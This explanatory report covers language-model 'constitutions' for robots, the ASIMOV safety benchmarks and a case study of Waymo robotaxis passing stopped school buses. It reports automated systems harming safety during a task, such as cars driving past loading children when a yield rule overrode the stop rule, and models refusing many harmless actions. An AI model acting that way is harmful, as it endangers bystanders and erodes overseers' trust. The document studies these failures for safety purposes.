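This gives 1.32 m for the nurse and 2 m for a patient who wants 2 m. Similarly, in Watanabe and colleagues' method, the demonstrations can shape the task but cannot override the written safety rule. The automatic stop in the virtual workshop also served as such a minimum. Participants formed their opinions while it was protecting them, so even if they had all reported feeling perfectly safe, that would not have been a reason to switch it off.

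## Written constitutions for robots that run on language models

Physical corrections can teach a robot how far to stay from a patient, but people can't physically correct it for every hazard in a home or hospital. The robot should also know not to stand a plastic jug on a hot stove or leave medicine beside a child. Roboticists call this semantic safety, because it depends on what things are and what people use them for. Language models have learned much of this common sense from text, so some developers write a list of general rules in ordinary sentences, which they call a constitution, and give it to the model that directs the robot.

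### From broad bans to generated rules

Google DeepMind announced its first robot constitution in January 2024. *Google writes 'Robot Constitution' to govern its AI* (Snyder, 2024) describes it as a set of safety-focused prompts inspired by Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. It was part of AutoRT, a training-data collection system that uses AI models to analyse a robot's surroundings and choose tasks for it. According to Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind Unveils Safer Robot Advances With 'Robot Constitution'*, the prompts told the model to avoid tasks involving humans, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances.

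Such broad bans cause few problems when the robot can choose its own tasks, since it can practise with a sponge instead of a knife. They don't work when a patient asks the robot to cut up her dinner. The engineers could add exceptions by hand, but they would have to anticipate every one.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, have AI models write the rules instead. The models use hospital injury reports and images of real scenes to generate text and pictures of undesirable situations, and then write rules against them. The same material forms the ASIMOV Benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell acceptable from unacceptable robot behaviour. The benchmark contains about 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

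Injury reports ground the rules in accidents that really happen, but they leave gaps. They record what people did to themselves and each other, so they will include many scalds and falls but hardly any hands crushed by a robot's gripper. They also leave out harms that don't send anyone to hospital, such as a robot reading someone's letters or following them down a corridor. A constitution based only on injuries would therefore cover safety much better than compliance. The images can fill some of the gaps, but only with problems that a model identifies from them.

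### One rule and two amendments

Suppose an injury report describes a toddler who pulled a cup of tea off a low table and scalded his arm. From this, a model writes a rule for a hospital robot that serves drinks:

Version 1: "I should not put hot drinks where people can reach them."

The rule would have prevented the accident, but it would also prevent the robot from serving tea to anyone. Sermanet and colleagues use an automatic amendment procedure to add nuance to rules like this. A model looks for a situation in which following the rule would be undesirable, then rewrites the rule to allow for it. Here the counterexample could be an adult patient who has asked for tea:

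Version 2: "I should not put hot drinks where children can reach them."

Now suppose that a nurse thinks of another patient, an adult whose hands shake badly. The model amends the rule again:

Version 3: "I should not put hot drinks where children, or adults who cannot handle them safely, can reach them."

| Where the robot would put the tea | What people want | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
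|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a low table beside a toddler | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Beside an adult patient who asked for it | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| On the nurses' desk | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Allow |
| Beside a patient whose hands shake badly | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse, if the robot knows about the tremor |

Version 1 matches what people want in two of the four cases and version 2 in three, so a benchmark that counts matches would score the first amendment as an improvement. But version 2 could scald someone, while version 1 only deprives people of tea. Anyone who amends a rule should therefore separately check the cases that the old version correctly refused. This takes little effort, because a model can judge thousands of stored cases again after each amendment, but it helps only if someone has stored a case like the patient with the tremor.

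Version 3 gets all four cases right on paper, but the robot has to know about the tremor, and the phrase "cannot handle them safely" leaves the model to make the judgement that the rule was supposed to settle. Further amendments could list medical conditions, temperatures and types of cup, but the rule would soon become very long and would still miss some cases. Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions of different lengths to explore this trade-off between general and specific rules.

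Writing conditional rules from the start can avoid some of the amendments. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a planning system with rules such as "never touch a person while holding a knife" instead of "never touch a person". Under the conditional rule, the robot can put down the knife and then help a patient out of a chair. The component that writes the rules receives general safety principles, the objects in the scene and the robot's skills, but not the user's instruction, so a persuasively worded request can't influence the rules. Another component checks the finished plan against the rules.

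### How often the model agrees with people

The model applies a constitution by reading the rules together with a description or picture of the scene and a proposed action, then judging whether the action is acceptable. If it isn't, the robot should not carry it out. Sermanet and colleagues take this idea from Constitutional AI, a way of steering language models by having a model judge responses against written principles.

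They measure success by how often the model's verdicts match people's. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), a report on a family of DeepMind robot models released at about the same time, defines this alignment score as the share of yes-or-no answers that match a human assessment of safety. People can supply only some of the labels for a benchmark of this size. Judging 3 million instructions once each, at ten seconds per instruction, would take about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

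Sermanet and colleagues report that generated constitutions did better than human-written ones and better than giving the model no constitution, with the best generated constitution reaching 84.3%. This supports generating rules from data, although the top score among several constitutions is usually due partly to luck on the particular questions asked.

Whether 84.3% is good depends on how often people agree with one another. On the driving comparisons in the Reasonable Crowd, a model with that score would be about as reliable as the median annotator. But people presumably agree more about cases like the tea and the toddler. If nearly everyone agrees about the cases in a benchmark, a model that gets 16 in 100 wrong is making mistakes that almost no person would make. An auditor would need the score broken down by how much the annotators agreed, as Helou and colleagues did for driving.

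The mix of cases matters too. Suppose a robot considers 1,000 actions, 50 of which people would call undesirable, and the model judges both kinds correctly 84.3% of the time:

undesirable actions refused: 0.843 × 50 ≈ 42

acceptable actions refused: 0.157 × 950 ≈ 149

The robot carries out eight undesirable actions, and about 78% of its refusals are mistakes. Staff who faced 149 needless refusals might start to override every refusal, including the 42 that were justified. A benchmark made mostly of undesirable situations could hide this problem, because it gives a model fewer chances to refuse something harmless.

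DeepMind also trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which reason about physical scenes, on examples like those in the benchmark. The trained models performed about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash on the visual scenes and injury scenarios, probably because the general model had already learned most of what these questions test. Training on examples also weakens one argument for a constitution, because some of the robot's standards are then stored in the network's weights, where nobody can read them.

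### What plain language makes easier

Sermanet and colleagues argue that a constitution is an ideal medium for governing robots because people can read and change it. A nurse who read version 2 of the tea rule could point out that it omits patients with a tremor, but she could hardly find that gap in the weights of a reward function. Rules in plain language also cover hazards that no engineer has measured. For example, "Do not put hot drinks where children can reach them" applies to a new kind of mug on an unfamiliar table, while a formula needs a sensor reading for each term. The hospital can also add a rule and expect the robot to use it the same day, without training a new policy.

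People can read a robot's rules and still be unable to predict what it will do. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) tests robot planners that receive 63 safety rules with every request. One rule requires the robot to avoid causing people "harm or discomfort". Read literally, it would stop a robot from helping a physiotherapist bend a stiff knee. Another requires it to "always prioritize the safety of myself and others" around hazardous materials, but does not specify whether the robot should damage itself to keep a chemical away from a person. Asimov's laws are shorter but settle this question by ranking the robot's own survival last. A long constitution needs a ranking too, as a traffic rulebook does, because several rules that each require the robot to "always prioritize" something do not establish which comes first.

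The model fills these gaps with its own interpretation, so the constitution and the particular model together specify the robot's behaviour. Google's reasoning models for robots went from version 1.5 in autumn 2025 to version 2 in July 2026. A hospital that kept its constitution word for word through that change could still find that its robot had started or stopped serving tea to certain patients. The hospital would therefore have to repeat its tests with every new model.

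A plain rule also provides no measured margin. Robustness could show that a cup is 5 cm too close to the edge of a table, but under "keep hot drinks away from the edge", the model can only classify the cup as too close or not. Engineers could ask for the model's confidence, but even complete confidence that the cup is too close would not show how far the robot should move it.

### Who thinks of the counterexample

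The amendment procedure is efficient because a model both finds the counterexamples and rewrites the rules. People then have to check the results, which may be difficult. In the first Lincoln Laboratory experiment, translating formal rules into English did not help participants validate them. People may do better with an ordinary sentence about tea, but they still have to think of a case that the rule gets wrong.

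A model that fails to account for patients with shaking hands will write neither the counterexample nor the exception. If the same model generates the test cases, they will omit these patients too. People who work with the robot are therefore most useful before the amendment, as a source of counterexamples. A ward's record of spills and near misses would be a good place to start, since it would include accidents that needed no treatment and so don't appear in national injury statistics.

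*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) criticizes safeguards for large AI models more generally. Most flag bad outputs after a model has produced them, and developers rely on testing to judge their safety because nothing guarantees it. A constitution in a prompt applies before the model produces an output, but it doesn't guarantee safety either, because the model can misapply a rule it has read.

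Other researchers use a language model's understanding of a rule but don't let the model make the final decision. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into checks that a computer runs while the robot works. Each check allows, modifies or blocks an action. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) combines symbolic legal rules with a learned model that predicts the effects of the robot's next actions, so the system can intervene before the robot does something illegal. Users can add rules while the robot is running, so rules don't have to be in plain language to be amended quickly. Both approaches require the rules to be translated correctly, because a check based on a mistranslated rule will consistently block the wrong actions.

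### Judging an action and carrying it out

A high score on described actions does not show that a robot will act safely. A benchmark question identifies the relevant action and asks whether it is acceptable, but a working robot has to notice for itself that an action might be unsafe. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, the models that almost never refused to put a power bank in a pot of water might well have called it dangerous if asked.

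ASIMOV-2.0, the 2025 successor to the original benchmark, comes closer to what a robot has to do. According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the new version covers rare injuries better and adds AI-generated videos. Some questions describe a scenario and ask which injury is most likely, without mentioning an action. In others, the model has to point to something in an image while respecting a physical limit, such as the weight a robot can lift. DeepMind's models did better on these pointing tasks after being trained to reason about safety before answering.

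*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced ASIMOV-2.0, found that models' performance differed between text and other kinds of input. This matters because a robot has to recognise danger from what it sees, not from a written description. The paper also notes that such gaps have to close before AI systems can meet the standards for safety functions in machines. For a function in continuous use, even the lowest of the four levels in one such standard, IEC 61508, allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If a robot faced one dangerous choice an hour and its model misjudged 5% of them, it would fail about once every 20 hours, which is 5,000 times too often.

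DeepMind therefore combines a model's judgement with other safeguards. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes several layers, in which a model reasons about whether an action is sensible and separate low-level systems handle matters such as avoiding collisions. For the tea, the model decides whether the patient should have it, and the low-level systems keep the arm from hitting her. Both are needed, because a robot can carry a scalding drink to a toddler without hitting anything, or spill a drink it was right to serve.

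On 30 July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) released Gemini Robotics 2 and a third benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark tests a reasoning model as the supervisor of a second model, which moves the robot. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists four tasks for the supervisor: enforcing safety constraints, monitoring the surroundings, judging whether an action is physically possible, and asking people when something is unclear. Asking people would help with version 3 of the tea rule. A robot that cannot tell whether a patient can manage a hot cup could ask the nurse, so the rule would not need a list of medical conditions.

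Google reports that its new reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, follows safety instructions and detects nearby people better than version 1.6 and other leading models. In one test, the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and let the robot resume work only once the area was clear. These are Google's own results, some on its own benchmarks, so they are not an independent assessment.

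Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this stopping feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Part of the difficulty is the time a model takes to detect people. If it took one second longer to detect the nurse in the earlier stopping-distance example, the robot would need 2.52 m to stop instead of 1.32 m, however well the model interpreted the rule against running into people.

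## Waymo's robotaxis and stopped school buses

Google's newest robot benchmark tests whether a model asks a person when something is unclear. Driverless cars from Waymo, which Alphabet owns along with Google, already do this. On 12 January 2026, one of them stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while children were boarding. Waymo had updated its whole fleet two months earlier to keep its cars from passing stopped school buses.

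All 50 states require drivers to halt for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). This rule is much clearer than most of what people want from robots, but Waymo's cars broke it, and people outside the company could seldom tell why.

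### What the school districts recorded

The incident that first prompted a federal investigation happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, learned of it from a media report. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

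The school districts reported more cases. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six in Atlanta between May and 11 November. Austin's school district listed 19 in a letter to Waymo dated 20 November. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of the Austin cases, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

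None of the cars hit anyone, but defining "safe" as causing no harm seems too generous to the car that passed the student. By that definition, all of these drives were safe but not compliant. The law makes drivers wait because children may step out where nobody can see them, and a driver who goes ahead relies on luck or quick reactions. Waymo uses a version of this argument to defend itself, pointing out that its cars' pedestrian-detecting sensors kept working as they drove past the buses.

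### A rule to stop and a rule to keep out of the way

Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

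Signal temporal logic can express the two requirements. "Signals on" means that the red lights are flashing or the stop arm is out. The ten-second figure is made up for the example.

Stop rule: G (at a school bus with signals on → speed = 0)

Yield rule: G (blocking a priority vehicle → F[0,10] (no longer blocking it))

Each rule is sensible by itself. Now suppose that a bus takes 40 seconds to load.

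| Time | What happens | Stop rule | Yield rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The bus extends its arm and the car halts. | Stay | No demand |
| 5 s | The car's software predicts that the bus wants to move and that the car is in its way. | Stay | Clear the path by 15 s |
| 15 s | Children are still boarding. | Stay | The deadline has arrived |
| 40 s | The bus retracts its arm and switches off its lights. | The car may go | 25 s overdue |

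If the car can clear the path only by driving on, it has to break one of the rules, either by passing the bus while children are boarding or by staying and missing the yield rule's deadline. Engineers might miss this conflict if they tested the rules separately.

This account is a reconstruction, because the recall report does not describe how Waymo's system represents such requirements. They could be explicit rules, penalties in a weighted sum or patterns that a neural network learned from data, any of which could produce the behaviour that Waymo describes.

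According to the report, the feature for priority vehicles had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The new predictions sometimes indicated that a car was blocking a bus that was in fact loading children. The two requirements came into conflict even though neither had changed. A company that retests only the component it has changed could easily miss such a conflict.

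### What the fix changed

Waymo's description of the remedy suggests that it changed the system's priorities rather than correcting the prediction that a loading bus was about to move. The updated system no longer puts clearing the way for other vehicles ahead of "appropriately remaining stationary" when a school bus has its signals on. In the example, the stop rule now outranks the yield rule, as it would in a rulebook. This fix is more robust because the car stays stopped even if the next release gets a prediction wrong.

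The word "appropriately" doesn't settle what a car waiting for a school bus should do when an ambulance comes up behind it. The new order suggests that the car should hold the ambulance up. Waymo may have made an exception for this case, but the report doesn't mention one.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October an internal committee decided to release the fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo says the installation followed "successful validation" but doesn't describe the tests. On 2 December its safety board decided to conduct a recall after reviewing how often human drivers pass buses illegally, and Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

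Waymo owned all the cars and had already installed the new software by then, so the filing did not change how they drove. It publicly recorded what the company thought had gone wrong and when it considered the repair complete. NHTSA later counted incidents from that completion date.

The filing also gives a reason to think there was more than one cause. Waymo linked the behaviour it described to 12 citations from 25 September to 14 November, but Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. If each of those led to a citation, as the district's later count of 20 implies, at least seven had a different cause or one that Waymo had not yet identified. If the behaviour began with the August release, as Waymo says, any earlier Atlanta case must also have had another cause.

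### More violations, and a test with seven buses

The first complaints that the fix had failed were premature, because the software update did not reach every car until 17 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that five of Austin's 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its software, but the cars involved may still have had the old version.

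Later violations are harder to excuse. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January. Another on 14 January involved a bus on a special-needs route. Published totals for that month differ slightly: Education Week (2026) reports 23 and School Transportation News reports 24. Atlanta's count had meanwhile risen to nine.

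The Austin district had asked Waymo in its November letter to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Such a ban is crude, but it works whatever the cause of the violations, and people can check it without understanding the software. It would also have stopped Waymo's service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company would comply. According to the district, Waymo refused.

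To help Waymo, the district offered it buses and a car park in early December. The company brought two cars to a session of about four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo described this to FOX 7 Austin as a "collaborative data collection" of light patterns and conditions, and said it was reviewing what it had learned. It has not said whether it trained its software on the recordings. The district recorded more violations after the session.

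Data from a car park could help a car recognise the lights and arms of unfamiliar buses, but would be of little use in a conflict that depended on what the software predicted a bus in traffic would do next. The district could not tell whether the session addressed the right problem without knowing why the cars were still passing its buses, and only Waymo had the records to find out.

### The remote agent's answer

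Part of the reason for the 12 January incident is public. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The bus had stopped on an undivided street with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The empty Waymo car was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop.

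Three cars then overtook the bus on its own side of the street. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past in the lane next to it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove on with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and the Waymo car had waited longer than several of the others.

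The change of priority in November could not have prevented this. Ranking the stop rule first has no effect if the car treats the signals as off, because the rule then doesn't apply. The car had correctly stopped, but it drove on because of a person's answer.

The preliminary report does not explain the agent's mistake. The picture may have been poor, or the agent may have misunderstood the question or hurried. Each cause would need a different remedy, none involving the rules for driving.

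Even careful agents would make such mistakes regularly in a large fleet. Waymo told Education Week that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Suppose there are 5,000 encounters, the cars ask for help in 4% of them, and agents wrongly release the car 1% of the time:

5,000 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 2 violations a week.

The 4% and the 1% are invented, but an agent who is right 99 times in 100 would seem reliable to most employers.

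Waymo could let remote agents keep a car waiting but not release it while the car's sensors still detect a flashing light or an extended stop arm. A car that mistook a parked bus for a loading one would then be stuck until someone came to fetch it. Asking a second agent before the car moves would be less drastic, but two people looking at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake.

NHTSA had already told Waymo, in a letter of 3 December (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria a car or an agent uses to decide that the car may pass a stopped school bus. The incident happened 40 days later, eight days before the answers were due.

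### A majority after the remedy date

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query (a review of whether a recall worked) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) broke the news three days later. NHTSA had found that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was in every car. The agency will now assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. As of the latest press reports, NHTSA had published no findings from the query.

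A majority after the fix sounds damning, but the period after the fix was also much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks. From 17 November 2025 to the opening of the query there were roughly 36 weeks of school, after subtracting holidays. If the fix had made no difference and nothing else had changed, 36 out of every 45 incidents, or 80%, would have come after it. Suppose that NHTSA counted 100 incidents, 60 of them after the fix:

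before: 40 / 9 ≈ 4.4 a week

after: 60 / 36 ≈ 1.7 a week.

The weekly rate would have fallen by more than 60% even though most of the incidents came later. A larger fleet or more diligent reporting would also raise the later count. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the opening document. The figure of 19 Austin violations, which the press still repeated in November 2026, cannot replace the total because it comes from the district's letter of a year earlier and leaves out nearly everything that happened after the fix.

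NHTSA's information request also covered a wider range of incidents than Waymo's recall. The recall concerned cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus and then set off too early because the software determined that they were in the way. NHTSA asked about any car that passed a school bus that had its stop arm out or was preparing to load. A car that never slowed down would count as an incident for NHTSA but fall outside the defect that Waymo said it had repaired. So would the car that the remote agent released, since it did not move off to make way for anyone. Waymo may therefore have removed the cause it named without stopping the behaviour that worried NHTSA.

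In response to the query, Waymo said that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened between November and March. However, the lack of citations does not establish that there were no violations. Schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires a camera on the bus and a police officer who reviews the footage, so a car could repeatedly pass stopped buses in a district without such cameras and never be cited.

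Waymo also said it would welcome further discussion of recall procedures for software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. The company has a point, because a recall treats the remedy as a part fitted on a particular day, but a car that obeyed the law in April 2026 may have been running software several versions newer than the remedy. If the violations did stop in March, a change that no recall report describes may have stopped them.

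### Better than human drivers

In December 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (quoted in KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*, 2025). Waymo usually supports such claims with its crash record. It reports 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have, and NPR notes that two outside analyses support the view that its cars are safer overall. But a crash record is little evidence of how the cars behave around school buses, because collisions there are so rare that a car could illegally pass stopped buses for years without hitting a child.

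Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires the number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus for each. FOX 7 reports more than 7,000 violations by human drivers in Austin, while the district had attributed 24 to Waymo by January. If the two figures cover the same months, Waymo was responsible for about one violation in 290. Its cars did better than the average vehicle only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that encountered a stopped bus, and nobody has published that share. Because Peña's claim concerns the updated software, a proper test would also exclude data from before 17 November.

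Waymo's encounters with stopped school buses should be easy to count, and NHTSA asked for the number for each vehicle. Human drivers' encounters are harder to count. The stop-arm cameras record vehicles that fail to stop, so someone would have to review complete recordings from a sample of buses to count the drivers who waited as well. The comparison would have to use similar roads, since drivers seem much more likely to pass a bus on a wide street like the one in Austin than on a narrow one. Waymo's own cameras might be a useful check, because each car that stops for a bus also films what the drivers around it do, but someone independent of the company would need access to those recordings.

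According to FOX 7, the Austin district says that about 98% of drivers who commit a violation do not commit another, whereas Waymo kept committing them. This comparison is not quite fair to Waymo, whose fleet encounters far more buses in a month than any commuter does in years. But the district is right to expect more from a fleet in one respect, because a correct software update changes every car, while fining one motorist does not teach the others.

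Even a convincing result in Waymo's favour might not satisfy the district, which wants the cars to obey the law every time, and Texas law does not excuse drivers for passing stopped school buses less often than others do.

### Who could see what

Four groups judged the cars' behaviour, each with different evidence.

| Who judged | What they could see | What they did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
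| Austin's school district and police | Video from cameras on the buses | Issued citations and asked Waymo to pause service | 15 days from Waymo's reassurance to the district's letter |
| Waymo | Sensor records and the workings of its software | Changed the software | 56 days from the first known event to the last updated car |
| NHTSA | A media report, then whatever Waymo supplied | Opened an evaluation and later a recall query | 25 days from the Atlanta incident to the evaluation; 354 days from the remedy date to the query |
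| NTSB | Video and the exchange with the remote agent | Published a preliminary report | 50 days from the incident to the report |

Waymo built the system, so it does not count as an auditor here. It was the only one of the four that could see both what the cars did and why, and it was by far the fastest to make changes. Even so, its cars were driving two million miles a week and covered about 16 million miles between the first known event and the end of the update.

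The district has cameras on 519 buses, according to School Transportation News. The footage could show that a car had passed a bus with its stop arm out, but not why. The car's software might have determined that the car was in the way, failed to detect the bus's lights, or received a wrong answer from a remote assistant in Michigan.

NHTSA tried to get both kinds of evidence. In its information request, it asked Waymo for video of each possible violation, starting at least 30 seconds before it and ending at least 30 seconds after, along with the car's planned path, its predictions of what others would do and an explanation of its decision. An investigator could use these records to sort the incidents by cause and check whether the cause named in the recall had disappeared. NHTSA depends on Waymo to supply them, although it can fine the company for refusing. It also does not approve automated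 driving systems before they go on the road, so it had no earlier list of required behaviour to check the August release against.

The parties also disagreed about what would count as fixing the problem. The district wanted a guarantee that no car would pass a bus illegally. In its recall report, Waymo considered the problem fixed once every car had software without the conflict. In its public statements, it compared its cars with human drivers and later pointed to the absence of citations. Waymo could have met its own standard in November 2025 and still have failed the district's in December.

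### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Waymo handled two other recalls in 2026 more cautiously. One covered 3,791 vehicles that could slow down for standing water on a higher-speed road and then drive into it (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo changed its operations on 20 April, before it had finished developing a software remedy. The other, in June, covered 3,871 cars that could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a way to detect such zones. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), an Albanian news report, says that California's motor-vehicle department barred the cars from the state's freeways in November over the same problem. This needs confirmation from an official source.

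In both recalls, Waymo limited where its cars could go before its engineers had finished a fix. The Austin district had asked for a similar restriction, that the cars stay off the road during school hours. Waymo refused because it believed it already had a fix.
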